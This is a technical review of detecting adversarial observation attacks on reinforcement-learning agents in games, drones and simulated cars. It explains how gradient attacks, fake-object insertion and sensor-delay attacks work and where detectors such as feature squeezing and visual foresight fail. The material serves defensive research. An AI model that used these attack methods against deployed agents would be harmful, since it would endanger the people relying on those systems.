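# Detecting Adversarial Inputs to Sequential Decision-Making Agents with Temporal Coherence and Explanation-Based Features

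## The agent, the attack and what a detector must decide

An adversarial input is an observation that an attacker has changed slightly to make a machine-learning system respond wrongly. The idea comes from image classification, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. The same weakness exists in agents, which are systems that repeatedly observe, act and receive the next observation, such as a program that plays a video game or a controller that flies a drone. Unlike a classifier's mistake, an agent's mistake changes the situation it faces next, and a run of mistakes can lose the game or crash the drone.

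Detection means judging, while the agent runs, whether someone has tampered with its observations. One kind of evidence is temporal coherence, which is how well an observation fits the observations and actions before it. Another is an explanation of the agent's decision, which estimates how much each input contributed to that decision. The explanation can shift when an attack pushes the agent towards a different action.

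### The observe-act loop

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop between agent and environment in notation that most of the field shares. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, and the agent receives an observation $x_t$, which may show only part of that state. The agent's policy is a function that maps $x_t$ to an action $a_t$, or to probabilities over actions. The environment then moves to $s_{t+1}$ and the cycle repeats. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it by trial and error to maximise the return, which is the total reward over an episode. A common variant, the deep Q-network (DQN), estimates the future return of each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

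An attack on observations replaces $x_t$ with an altered $x'_t$ between the environment and the policy. It does not change the true state, such as the position of the ball in the game. Schott and colleagues point out that the altered observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision.

A single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is travelling, so many policies take a stack of recent frames as input. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used the standard input for Atari games, which is the last four frames in greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers per decision. A frame that an attacker has altered can therefore stay in the agent's input for several steps and affect more than one decision.

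Atari agents choose from a short list of discrete actions, between 3 and 18 in the games used in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017). The drone agent in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) instead sets a continuous forward speed and yaw rate, which is how fast the drone turns left or right. An attack on an agent with discrete actions either changes the chosen action or fails, but an attack on the drone can also make the yaw rate slightly wrong.

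### How an attacker computes the change

The simplest widely used attack is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ the policy's output, a weighting over actions. The loss $J$ measures how far $y$ is from a distribution that puts all its weight on the agent's preferred action. The gradient shows which direction to change each pixel to raise this loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, and the preferred action loses weight. Huang and colleagues assume that the policy plays well, so that its preferred action is the right one to attack. A DQN picks the highest-valued action, and this choice does not change with tiny input changes, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.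 They therefore convert the DQN's action values into probabilities when computing the attack.

Tiny changes to many inputs can have a large effect because they add up. If the output were a linear function $w^\top x$, the FGSM change would move it by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With 28,224 inputs and $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is about 28 times the average absolute weight. Real networks are not linear, but over short distances they are often close enough to linear for the approximation to work.

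The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) repeats the gradient step many times with a smaller step size. Schott and colleagues estimate that this takes tens to hundreds of passes through the network, compared with one for FGSM. Carlini-Wagner attacks usually search for the smallest change that alters the output, which takes thousands of passes or more. A universal perturbation is one fixed change, computed in advance, that the attacker adds to every observation.

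The perturbation size $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to any one input value, so its meaning depends on the scale of the inputs. Huang and colleagues scale pixels from 0 to 1, so their $\epsilon = 0.001$ is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image, which has levels from 0 to 255. They note that the change vanishes on conversion to 8 bits. A very small change is therefore enough, but the attacker would have to make it after the camera image has become network input. Lin and colleagues used 0.003, about three quarters of a level. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compared attacks on Atari agents at up to 0.01, or two and a half levels, and went up to 0.05 when they tested defences. For a test on photographs, the same paper gives $\epsilon = 10$ on a scale that runs to about 250,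 which is equivalent to about 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale.

### From the first demonstrations to 2025

Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained with three algorithms on each of four Atari games. In many cases, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.001$ cut the score by half or more. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, but policies from the other two algorithms were vulnerable too. Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with showing in the same year that DQNs are vulnerable.

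Later work showed that the harm comes from the direction of the perturbation. In Tekgul and Marchal's experiments, FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.01$ took a DQN agent for Pong from winning every point (a return of 21) to losing every point (−21), while random noise of the same size caused no significant drop. Attacks also work beyond games with discrete actions. In a simulation by Hickling and colleagues, BIM attacks lowered the share of obstacle courses that a drone completed from 97% to 35%. Continuous control can be harder to attack, however. On two simulated walking robots, Tekgul and Marchal had no action values to push down, so they lowered the network's estimate of how good the situation was, and they needed $\epsilon$ of 0.2 or more to fool the policy effectively.

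By October 2025, known attacks extended well beyond altering observations. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks by whether they target states, actions, rewards or the model itself. They find that most still target the state space, which includes what the agent observes, and that most defences suit particular attacks and none works against every attack.

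### Fixing the threat model

A detector that works against one attacker may fail against another, so its builder has to state a threat model, which specifies the attacker the detector is meant to work against.

A white-box attacker has the policy's weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but can train a substitute policy on the same task and craft attacks against it, since adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. Huang and colleagues tested substitutes trained with the same algorithm as the target and with different ones. The attacks weakened as the attacker knew less, but in most games even a substitute trained with a different algorithm lowered the score significantly. Keeping the weights secret is therefore a weak defence, at least where the attacker has access to the training environment.

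The builder also has to say which inputs the attacker can change. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) describes the early attacks as full-state, meaning they can perturb every pixel. Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total perturbation on a few pixels. With 28,224 inputs and $\epsilon = 0.001$, that total is enough to turn about 28 pixel values from black to white. In one Pong example, the best such perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one. For a given $\epsilon$, these concentrated attacks did the most damage, and a detector tuned to faint noise over the whole image might miss them. A drone's inputs may come from separate sources. The agent of Hickling and colleagues processes a depth image and positional data separately before combining them, and an attacker who can change one may not be able to change the other.

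FGSM computes its change for the whole stack of frames at once, so applying it in full means rewriting frames that the agent has already stored. Tekgul and Marchal consider this unrealistic, because an attacker who could write to the agent's memory would not need subtle perturbations. Their attacker can read the memory but not alter it, and adds a precomputed change to each frame as it arrives. Lin and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot change stored observations. This matters for a detector that relies on history, because the attacker cannot alter past frames once they are stored, though it may have perturbed them as they arrived.

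The attacker may perturb every observation, every $N$th one, or only the critical ones, where the agent strongly prefers one action. Lin and colleagues use an attack ratio, the probability of an attack at each step, and set it to 0.5 when they score their detector. Time also limits which attacks are feasible. Tekgul and Marchal measured 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds for FGSM on Pong and 0.027 milliseconds for adding a universal perturbation, with about 16 milliseconds available between frames. On their hardware, ten gradient steps would barely fit into that interval and a hundred would not. Faster machines loosen this limit, so it is a poor basis for a defence.

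Finally, attackers differ in what they know about the detector. A static attacker does not know that it exists, while an adaptive attacker knows the detector and shapes the perturbation to avoid it. Lin and colleagues assumed a static attacker and called defence against an adaptive one an open problem. A detection rate measured against a static attacker is best read as an upper estimate of the rate against an adaptive one.

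### Scoring the detector

At each step, a detector typically computes a number from the current observation, and often earlier ones, and raises an alarm if the number passes a threshold. Detectors are hard to compare because many studies choose their own tasks and attacks, and Wu and colleagues found no unified standard for evaluation in the field.

The usual measures are based on four counts. True positives (TP) are attacked observations that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. False positives (FP) are clean observations that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are those it does not flag. The table shows these measures for a hypothetical detector that, given 10,000 observations, catches 90% of the attacked ones and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

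| Measure | Formula | Half attacked | 1 in 100 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% | 5% |

The detector is the same in both columns. When attacks become rare, its accuracy rises slightly but its precision falls sharply, because it raises 495 false alarms and only 90 correct ones. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate in the last column. Published tests often attack a large share of steps, so their precision does not carry over to an agent that is rarely attacked. Recall and the false-positive rate do carry over if the attacks and the clean observations are of the same kind. Both still depend on the threshold, which is why Lin and colleagues report precision-recall curves over a range of thresholds.

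Detection delay is the time, or the number of steps, from the first attacked observation to the first alarm. It includes the detector's computing time and any wait for enough history. A typical Atari agent makes 15 decisions a second, so a detector that had to collect ten attacked steps first would respond after two thirds of a second. A false-positive rate also needs a stated unit, since a rate per frame and a rate per episode are different quantities.

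What counts as an attack is less settled. Many perturbations fail to change the agent's action. Lin and colleagues count only the successful ones as positives, arguing that including failed attempts can make a detector's performance look unreasonably high. Including them can also make it look worse, so the choice can change which of two detectors has the higher recall. Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 frames and changes the action in 600. A detector that compares actions flags 540 of those 600 but only 40 of the 400 in which the action stayed the same. Its recall is 90% if only successful attacks count and 58% if every perturbed frame does. A second detector, which responds to traces in the pixels, flags 420 of the 600 and 380 of the 400, so its recall is 70% under the first rule and 80% under the second.

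Counting only successful attacks as positives suits an operator who wants to prevent wrong actions, while counting every perturbed frame suits one who wants to know whether an attacker is present. Under the first rule, the evaluator must decide how to treat failed attempts. Excluding them means that alarms on them count as neither true nor false positives, while treating them as clean makes every such alarm a false positive and lowers precision. With continuous actions, the evaluator must also decide how many degrees per second of change in yaw rate make an attack successful, because almost any perturbation changes the yaw rate a little.

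## What detectors built for single images cannot see

The earliest detectors of adversarial inputs protected image classifiers, which receive unrelated pictures one at a time, whereas an agent's observations follow from one another. In 2017 Lin and colleagues pointed out that existing detectors used a single frame per decision, and they adapted three of them to Atari agents for comparison with their own. All three look for traces of an attack in the current input without checking whether it follows from the previous one.

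### Three detectors from image classification

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed running the network on the original image and again on a simplified copy. An adversarial perturbation usually depends on fine detail in the pixel values. Filtering out that detail often removes the attack's effect, while a clean image should give much the same output before and after. One of their filters reduces the number of grey or colour levels. To keep $i$ bits, it multiplies each pixel value (between 0 and 1) by $2^i - 1$, rounds the result and divides by $2^i - 1$ again. Another is the median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood and so removes isolated bright or dark pixels. The detector then computes

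$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \lVert g(x) - g(x_{\mathrm{squeezed}}) \rVert_1$$

where $g(x)$ is the network's list of output probabilities. The score adds up the absolute differences between the two lists, so it runs from 0 to 2. Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 on the observed frame, and 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 on the filtered one. The score is 1.6, which suggests an attack. If the filtered frame had given 0.86, 0.08 and 0.06, the score would have been 0.08. With several filters, the detector uses the largest score.

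Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of clean images exceeded it. The threshold was about 0.003 for handwritten digits but 1.14 for small colour photographs, because filtering a colour photograph often changes the classifier's output even without an attack. The best combinations of filters caught 98% of successful attacks on the digits and about 85% on two sets of photographs. On both sets of photographs, the detector caught more than 90% of Carlini-Wagner attacks. But it caught only 21% of FGSM attacks and 55% of BIM attacks on the small photographs, and 43% and 64% on the larger ones. These lower rates matter for agents because FGSM and short runs of BIM are the gradient attacks most likely to be fast enough to run between an agent's frames.

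Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter code and rebuilds the image from that code. They trained it only on clean images, so it should rebuild clean images well and unfamiliar ones less well. The detector's score is the reconstruction error:

$$E(x) = \lVert x - \mathrm{ae}(x) \rVert_p$$

Here $\mathrm{ae}(x)$ is the rebuilt image, and a larger $p$ gives more weight to the pixels with the largest errors. Meng and Chen chose the threshold from clean validation images to keep the false-positive rate below a set limit, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

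Meng and Chen found that this test works less well when the reconstruction error is small, which is a problem for agents because very small perturbations can mislead them. Suppose the autoencoder's typical error on a clean frame is 0.01 per pixel, on the 0-to-1 scale, and an attack with $\epsilon = 0.003$ adds a change that the autoencoder does not reproduce. If the two errors are unrelated, the total rises only to $\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.003^2} \approx 0.0104$, an increase that ordinary variation between frames could easily hide. They therefore added a second test, which runs the classifier on both the original and the rebuilt image and measures how far the two outputs differ. This is close to feature squeezing with a learned filter, and it can expose a small pixel change that has a large effect on the output.

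The third detector uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units on each pass. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, left dropout on after training and ran each image through the network 50 times. Each pass uses a slightly different network, and the variance of the outputs measures how much these networks disagree:

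$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{y}_i^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{y}_i\Big)^2$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability of one class on pass $i$, and $T$ is the number of passes. The detector averages $U$ over the classes. $U$ is zero if every pass gives a probability of 0.9, and 0.16 if half the passes give 0.9 and half give 0.1. The networks should agree on inputs like those in the training data and disagree on other inputs.

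Feinman and colleagues combined this variance with an estimate of how close the image is to the training images in the network's last hidden layer. On handwritten digits, the combination reached an AUC of 92.6%. The AUC, or area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, is the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random unattacked one. Some of the unattacked images contained random noise, so a detector that only reacted to noise would have done badly.

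Lin and colleagues had to adapt each method to Atari. For feature squeezing they used the recommended settings, including a median filter over 2-by-2 blocks of pixels. Their autoencoder used the architecture of their frame-prediction network without the part that takes in the agent's actions. For the dropout detector they trained a DQN agent with 20% dropout and ran each frame through it 30 times, having found that going beyond 20 passes made little difference. This detector needs a policy trained with dropout, whereas the other two can protect an existing policy. In their tests, frame prediction compared favourably with all three.

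### A detector that profiles a driving policy

A detector designed for agents can also ignore history. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues protected an agent driving a simulated car on a motorway. Their detector reads the activations of the policy's two hidden layers, 512 numbers that the network computes on the way to choosing an action. They recorded these activations at one random step from each of 500 episodes of normal driving and fitted standard anomaly-detection methods to them. At run time, the detector flags any step whose activations lie far from the normal ones. This adds little computation because the policy has already computed the activations.

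The car's observation lists the positions and velocities of nearby vehicles, so a single step contains some information about motion. But the detector receives neither the previous observation nor the last action, so it cannot check whether a vehicle's new position agrees with the velocity reported one step earlier.

Pintor and colleagues tested attacks that made the car brake, speed up or keep changing lanes. Eight of the 11 anomaly-detection methods had an AUC that rounded to 1.00 against all three attacks. But the attacks were strong. Their size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, was 3.0, which is enough to move nine inputs across their whole range from 0 to 1. The results show that one step can be enough to detect an attack when the perturbation pushes the policy's activations far from normal, but they are weaker evidence about faint attacks.

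The detector also reduced crashes, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of clean steps. An alarm ended the run, as if the car had stopped in the emergency lane. Episodes lasted up to 40 steps, so if false alarms were independent across steps, about 98% of full-length clean episodes would contain at least one. Even a poor detector would prevent many crashes if it stopped the car that often.

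Pintor and colleagues object that earlier detectors based on state transitions require the agent to know the environment's states fully. Even so, they suggest adding the sequence of the agent's actions to their own detector, and the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD3) uses this same evidence.

### What one observation leaves out

All four detectors compute a score $D(x_t)$ from the current input alone. A detector with history can compute $D(x_t, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \ldots)$, where $x_{t-1}$ is the previous observation and $a_{t-1}$ is the action the agent took after it. The extra inputs matter because the environment's dynamics limit what can follow a given state and action.

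If an attacker replaces $x_t$ with an observation that also occurs in normal operation, $D(x_t)$ is the same as in normal operation. If the attacker draws the replacements at random from normal operation, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean observations will also flag 5% of the replacements, so its recall equals its false-positive rate. A better network or a different threshold cannot help, because the replacement itself contains no evidence of the attack.

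In a hypothetical ball game on an 84-by-84-pixel screen, the policy reads one frame at a time. The ball moves 3 pixels right and 2 pixels down at each step. It was last at column 40, row 30, so it should now be at column 43, row 32. The attacker erases it there and draws it at column 43, row 60, and the agent moves its paddle down to meet it.

Each of the four detectors would probably accept this frame. The altered frame is identical to one that could occur in normal play, so filtering it should change the policy's output no more than usual. The autoencoder was trained on frames with the ball in that region, so it should reconstruct this one well. The dropout networks should agree on moving the paddle down, and the hidden-layer activations should look like those of any frame with a low ball. Comparing the frame with the previous one exposes the attack, because the ball appears to have travelled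 about 30 pixels in one step, when its normal speed is 3.6 pixels per step.

If the ball covers 4 pixels, an attacker can erase it and draw a fake one elsewhere by altering only 8 pixel values, fewer than Huang and colleagues allowed in their concentrated attacks. In their Pong example, the fake ball appeared alongside the real one. A single-frame detector could in principle recognise two balls as abnormal, but it would not have this clue if the attacker erased the real ball.

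Sometimes even two consecutive frames are not enough to reveal an attack. Suppose the paddle moves 4 pixels up or down at each step, depending on the agent's action. The agent chooses "up", and the attacker supplies a frame in which the paddle has moved 4 pixels down. Both frames are normal, and so is the movement between them. Only a detector that also receives the agent's action can detect the attack.

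### Genuine data at the wrong time

An attacker can also mislead an agent with real but outdated data. In *STA* (Split Temporal Adversary), Xiong and Chang (2026) attacked simulated cars whose policies combine a camera image with numerical readings such as speed and planned waypoints. At a chosen step, the attack replaces either the image or the readings with those from ten steps earlier and leaves the other input current. A second learned policy decides when to attack and which input to delay, with at most 30 attacks in an episode of up to 50 steps. This attacking policy can observe the driving policy's actions but not its weights.

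The delays caused many more collisions than the perturbations did for two of the policies. For a policy trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the delays raised the collision rate from about 7% to 36%, while gradient-based perturbations, also applied at chosen moments, raised it to 17%. For a driving policy based on a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, the delays caused collisions in 62% of episodes and the perturbations in 2%. A policy designed to withstand altered observations collided more often under the perturbations (32%) than under the delays (19%). Resistance to one type of attack is therefore a poor guide to resistance to the other. Timing also mattered, since delaying one input at random steps did not increase collisions for the PPO policy.

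Xiong and Chang tested no detectors, so any conclusion about detection is an inference from their attack. A delayed camera image is a real image, so a detector that examines only the image has nothing unusual to find. A single-step detector that also reads the current speed and waypoints might do better, because an old image may not match them. Checking timestamps is not a reliable substitute. Xiong and Chang explain that software for matching sensor messages usually compares their reported times and not their content, so an attacker who can falsify the times can get old data accepted as current.

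A detector that kept past images could notice the start of the delay, when the scene jumps back ten steps. If the attacker keeps delaying the camera, the images then follow one another normally again, but they show the effects of the car's actions late. When the car brakes, for example, the road in the image keeps approaching at full speed for another ten steps. Detecting this lag requires a record of the actions as well as the images.

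### How much a sequence can add

Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion (2023), in *Know Your Enemy*, compared judgements from one time step with judgements from a sequence. They used a simulated football game between a kicker and a goalkeeper. Some goalkeepers played normally, while others followed adversarial policies that earlier researchers had trained to confuse the kicker with odd movements, such as contorting on the ground. The kicker's observations were accurate throughout, so the study concerns an opponent's behaviour rather than altered pixels.

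The classifiers used either the kicker's observations or its network's activations to distinguish the two kinds of goalkeeper. The best conventional method reached about 71% accuracy when given a single time step. An LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information forward from step to step, reached about 98% on whole episodes.

Some of that gain may come from the change of classifier, because Caulfield Curley and colleagues do not report results for a neural network restricted to one step. The task also differs, since an adversarial goalkeeper may look normal at some moments and has more chances to behave oddly over a whole episode. During play, the LSTM still correctly identified adversarial goalkeepers in 90% of cases from the kicker's observations by averaging its last 35 predictions, and it was unsure in the rest. The kicker's average win rate rose from 55% to 72% when it responded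 to an alarm by replacing the goalkeeper's current position with its starting position.

Sequences also matter when the agent has a memory. Some agents use a world model, a learned internal summary of the environment that they update with each observation. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on such agents, reports that perturbed observations contaminate this summary and that the errors compound over time. Attacking every other frame still did substantial damage, which suggests that one clean frame was not enough for the agent to recover fully. A single-frame detector could therefore correctly classify the current frame as clean while the agent acts on a summary that earlier frames have corrupted.

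### Where the argument stops

The policy in the ball example reads one frame at a time, whereas the usual Atari policy reads a stack of four. Feature squeezing and dropout both use the policy's output, so on Atari agents they indirectly use a short history of frames. A ball that jumps across the screen could disturb that output, and the detectors might detect the jump.

The stack covers little time, though. If the attacker moves the false ball smoothly after its first jump, the stack contains both real and false positions for only three decisions, or a fifth of a second at the usual Atari rate. From the fourth decision on, all four frames show the false ball on a plausible path. The stack also leaves out the agent's actions, so a detector cannot tell from the stack alone whether the paddle moved the way the agent intended.

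History has a blind spot of its own. A universal perturbation $\delta$ is the same in every frame, so it cancels when a detector subtracts one frame from the next:

$$(x_t + \delta) - (x_{t-1} + \delta) = x_t - x_{t-1}$$

Differences between frames reveal the attack only when it starts or stops, and at pixels too dark or too bright to take the full change. A detector that relied on these differences alone could miss most of the attack. A single-image detector could detect the attack at every step, because the perturbation is present in every frame.

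Lin and colleagues regard temporal evidence as a complement to methods that examine a single input, and suggest combining the two. Wu and colleagues describe a more recent detector that does this. One part separates the fine-grained pattern of a perturbation from the content of the observation, and another checks whether the motion between frames and the sequence of states are continuous.

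## Comparing each frame with a predicted frame

The detector that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2017 predicts the current frame from history. It runs the policy on both the predicted and observed frames, and raises an alarm if the action probabilities clearly differ. They called the prediction network a visual foresight module. To their knowledge, no earlier defence had used temporal coherence to protect a neural-network policy.

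### From a predicted frame to an alarm

At step $t$, the frame predictor $G$ takes the last $m$ observations and the $m$ actions that went with them:

$$\hat{x}_t = G(x_{t-m:t-1},\; a_{t-m:t-1})$$

The policy $\pi$ then processes the predicted frame $\hat{x}_t$ and the observed frame $x_t$ separately. The detector measures the L1 distance between the two lists of action probabilities, the same sum of absolute differences that feature squeezing uses:

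$$D_t = \sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid \hat{x}_t) - \pi(a \mid x_t)\big|$$

The detector flags the frame if this distance exceeds a threshold $H$. Other measures of distance would also work. The method needs no examples of attacks and no changes to the policy.

The usual Atari policy reads four frames at once, so the predicted frame replaces only the newest, and the policy's actual and predicted inputs share the other three. Tekgul and Marchal, who rebuilt the detector from scratch for their own experiments, used three stored frames to predict the fourth.

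The filtered copy that feature squeezing uses as its second input keeps any large change the attacker has made, whereas the predicted frame does not depend on $x_t$. In the ball game described earlier, filtering leaves the false ball at row 60, but a good predictor puts the ball at row 32, so the policy moves the paddle to a different place when given the predicted frame. Because the predictor receives the action, the detector can also flag a paddle that moved the wrong way.

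Comparing action probabilities gives most weight to the differences that affect the decision. Comparing the two frames pixel by pixel would be simpler, but ordinary prediction errors could hide the attack. Suppose the predictor places a 4-pixel ball two pixels too far to the left, so that 8 pixel values are wrong by 1 on the 0-to-1 scale. The squared errors add up to 8, whereas an FGSM attack with $\epsilon = 0.003$ on all 7,056 pixels of the frame adds only about 0.06. Yet the policy may well choose the same action despite the misplaced ball, while the attack is designed to change that action.

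The table gives four invented cases for a policy that chooses between up, stay and down.

| Case | Predicted frame | Observed frame | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that changes the action | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.75 | 1.40 |
| Clean frame | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.76, 0.18, 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Attack on a nearly indifferent policy | 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.37, 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Clean frame with an unexpected enemy | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 | 1.30 |

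In the first case the distance is 0.70 + 0 + 0.70 = 1.40, and in the second it is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08. A threshold of 0.5 separates them. It misses the third case, in which the attack changes the agent's action from up to stay but barely changes the probabilities. Lowering the threshold enough to catch this attack would also flag the clean frame above it. The fourth case is a false alarm, because the enemy could not have been predicted.

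If the agent always takes its most probable action, the score can miss an action change only when the policy has no strong preference. Let $p$ be the probabilities for the predicted frame and $q$ those for the observed one. Suppose action $i$ is the most probable under $p$, and the attack makes action $j$ the most probable under $q$. Then

$$D_t \;\ge\; (p_i - q_i) + (q_j - p_j) \;=\; (p_i - p_j) + (q_j - q_i) \;\ge\; p_i - p_j$$

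The distance is at least $i$'s lead over $j$ on the predicted frame. With a threshold of 0.5, an attack that changes the action can go undetected only if that lead was 0.5 or less.

Such a miss often does little harm, since a nearly indifferent agent may have little to lose from either action. But a DQN produces action values, which must be converted to probabilities for this comparison, and the conversion affects how indifferent the policy appears. Suppose three actions have values of 10.0, 9.9 and 9.8. The standard conversion, a softmax, gives probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at a temperature of 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.05. If an attack swaps the first and last values, the distance is 0.13 at the higher temperature and 1.70 at the lower one. The lower temperature also magnifies the effect of small prediction errors on clean frames, so a builder has to choose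 the temperature and the threshold together. Tekgul and Marchal describe the comparison in terms of action values, so their threshold of 0.01 is not comparable with a threshold on probabilities.

### Training the frame predictor

Lin and colleagues took the design of their predictor from Oh, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*. An encoder turns the recent frames into a list of features, a middle layer adjusts those features for the agent's action, and a decoder turns the result into an image. The middle layer computes

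$$h' = W^{\mathrm{dec}}\big(W^{\mathrm{enc}} h \odot W^{a} a\big) + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of features and $a$ is a list with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. The $W$ terms are learned weights, $b$ is a learned offset, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. This multiplication lets each action transform the features differently, so the same frame can lead to different predictions for "up" and "down". With the 2,048 features that Oh and colleagues used, the version above needs about 8 million weights, compared with about 75 million for a separate matrix for each of 18 actions.

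They also trained a version without the action. It predicted how other objects moved but failed on the object the agent controls. Its average squared error was not much higher in any game except *Seaquest*, because the controlled object covers only a small part of the screen. Low pixel error therefore doesn't guarantee that a predictor suits a detector, since the agent's next action can depend heavily on its own position.

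The training loss averages the squared error over $K$ steps of prediction. For one training sequence it is

$$L_K = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{t}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat{x}_{t+k} - x_{t+k} \rVert^2$$

When the network predicts several steps ahead, it has to use its own predictions as input after the first step, so small mistakes can grow. Lin and colleagues followed the original training procedure, training the network first on one-step predictions, then on three-step and finally on five-step predictions. The detector uses only one-step predictions, but training on longer ones may still help because the network learns to work from slightly wrong frames.

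For each game, they recorded 1,000,000 frames of play by trained DQN agents, about 18 and a half hours at 15 frames a second. The agents took a random action 30% of the time. An attacked agent may often make moves that a well-trained agent rarely makes, such as moving away from the ball or into an enemy. Without random actions, the predictor would have few examples of what follows such moves, and it could be least accurate during an attack.

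### The test on five Atari games

Lin and colleagues tested the detector on *Pong*, *Seaquest*, *Freeway*, *Chopper Command* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. For each game, they trained DQN agents from three random starting points and used only the agents that reached at least 80% of the maximum reward. The attacks were FGSM, BIM and a Carlini-Wagner attack, each with $\epsilon = 0.003$ on the 0-to-1 scale. The attacker attacked half of all steps on average, and they counted only successful attacks as positives. They compared the detector with the adapted versions of feature squeezing, the autoencoder and dropout.

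They ran the agent five times per game and plotted average precision-recall curves. Visual foresight compared favourably with the other three detectors in all five games under the different attacks. This is good evidence that the prediction added useful information, because the autoencoder was nearly the same network and had the same amount of training data. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of history, because the autoencoder also lacked the agent's actions.

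In a more demanding test, Lin and colleagues attacked the agent continuously for 200 frames at a time (about 13 seconds of play), so the predictor's inputs soon consisted entirely of perturbed frames. In the three games they plotted, the distance between the action probabilities still rose during the attacks and fell between them. Each plot covers a single run, so it shows that the signal can survive a long attack but does not give a detection rate.

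They also tested how the predictor's accuracy affects detection by saving six versions of the *Pong* predictor during training, from 40,000 to 640,000 iterations. Versions with a lower squared error detected adversarial inputs better, as measured by average precision, which summarises a precision-recall curve in one number. This supports training the predictor for longer, but because the experiment covered only one simple game, it cannot show how low the error has to be elsewhere.

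Hickling and colleagues later wrote that the method was 60 to 100% accurate, depending on the attack. The original paper doesn't include this figure. It reports detection as precision-recall curves, and calculating accuracy would also require a specific threshold and the number of clean frames that the detector passed correctly. The range is therefore a poor benchmark for newer detectors.

### Acting on the predicted frame

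An image classifier can reject a suspicious picture, but a game or a flight continues while the agent decides what to do. When the detector flags a frame, Lin and colleagues have the agent act on the predicted frame instead. This requires no further computation because the policy has already processed the predicted frame to compute the score.

They varied the share of attacked steps from none to all and averaged the rewards over five runs per game. The agent kept much of its performance even when a large share of steps was attacked. Taking a random action after each alarm worked less well, which shows that the benefit came from the content of the predicted frame and not just from ignoring the altered one.

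Tekgul and Marchal's reimplementation of visual foresight independently supports its effectiveness against FGSM, the simplest attack. With the defense, the DQN agent for *Pong* kept its full return of 21 under FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.01$, 0.02 and 0.05. The undefended agent lost every point at 0.01. In *Freeway*, FGSM reduced the undefended agent's return from 34 to 0, while the defended agent averaged about 32.6 at all three values of $\epsilon$. The defense recovered much less of the return against several universal perturbations.

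The defense also lowered the agent's average score in *Freeway* when there was no attack, from 34.0 to 32.0, or about 6%. Presumably, the agent's predictions were wrong often enough to cause false alarms, after which it acted on a predicted frame that was less accurate than the one it had observed. In *Pong*, the defense did not lower the score when there was no attack.

How long an agent can rely on predicted frames depends on the predictor's input. The predictor can keep using observed frames, which the attacker may still be altering, or its own earlier predictions, whose errors accumulate. Oh and colleagues tested the second option without an attacker. Their DQN agent played from predicted frames only, and they reset the predictor with real frames at regular intervals. Scores stayed very close to normal when resets were only a few steps apart. With 100 steps between resets, the agent still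 did much better than random play in three of the five games. An attack of 200 frames lasts twice as long, so an agent that relied only on its own predictions could perform poorly before the attack ended.

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) instead tries to remove the noise from the observation. A cleaned frame can still contain a new enemy that a predicted frame would leave out. But denoising starts from the observation the attacker altered, so it is better suited to removing faint noise than a convincing false object.

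### When the prediction is wrong

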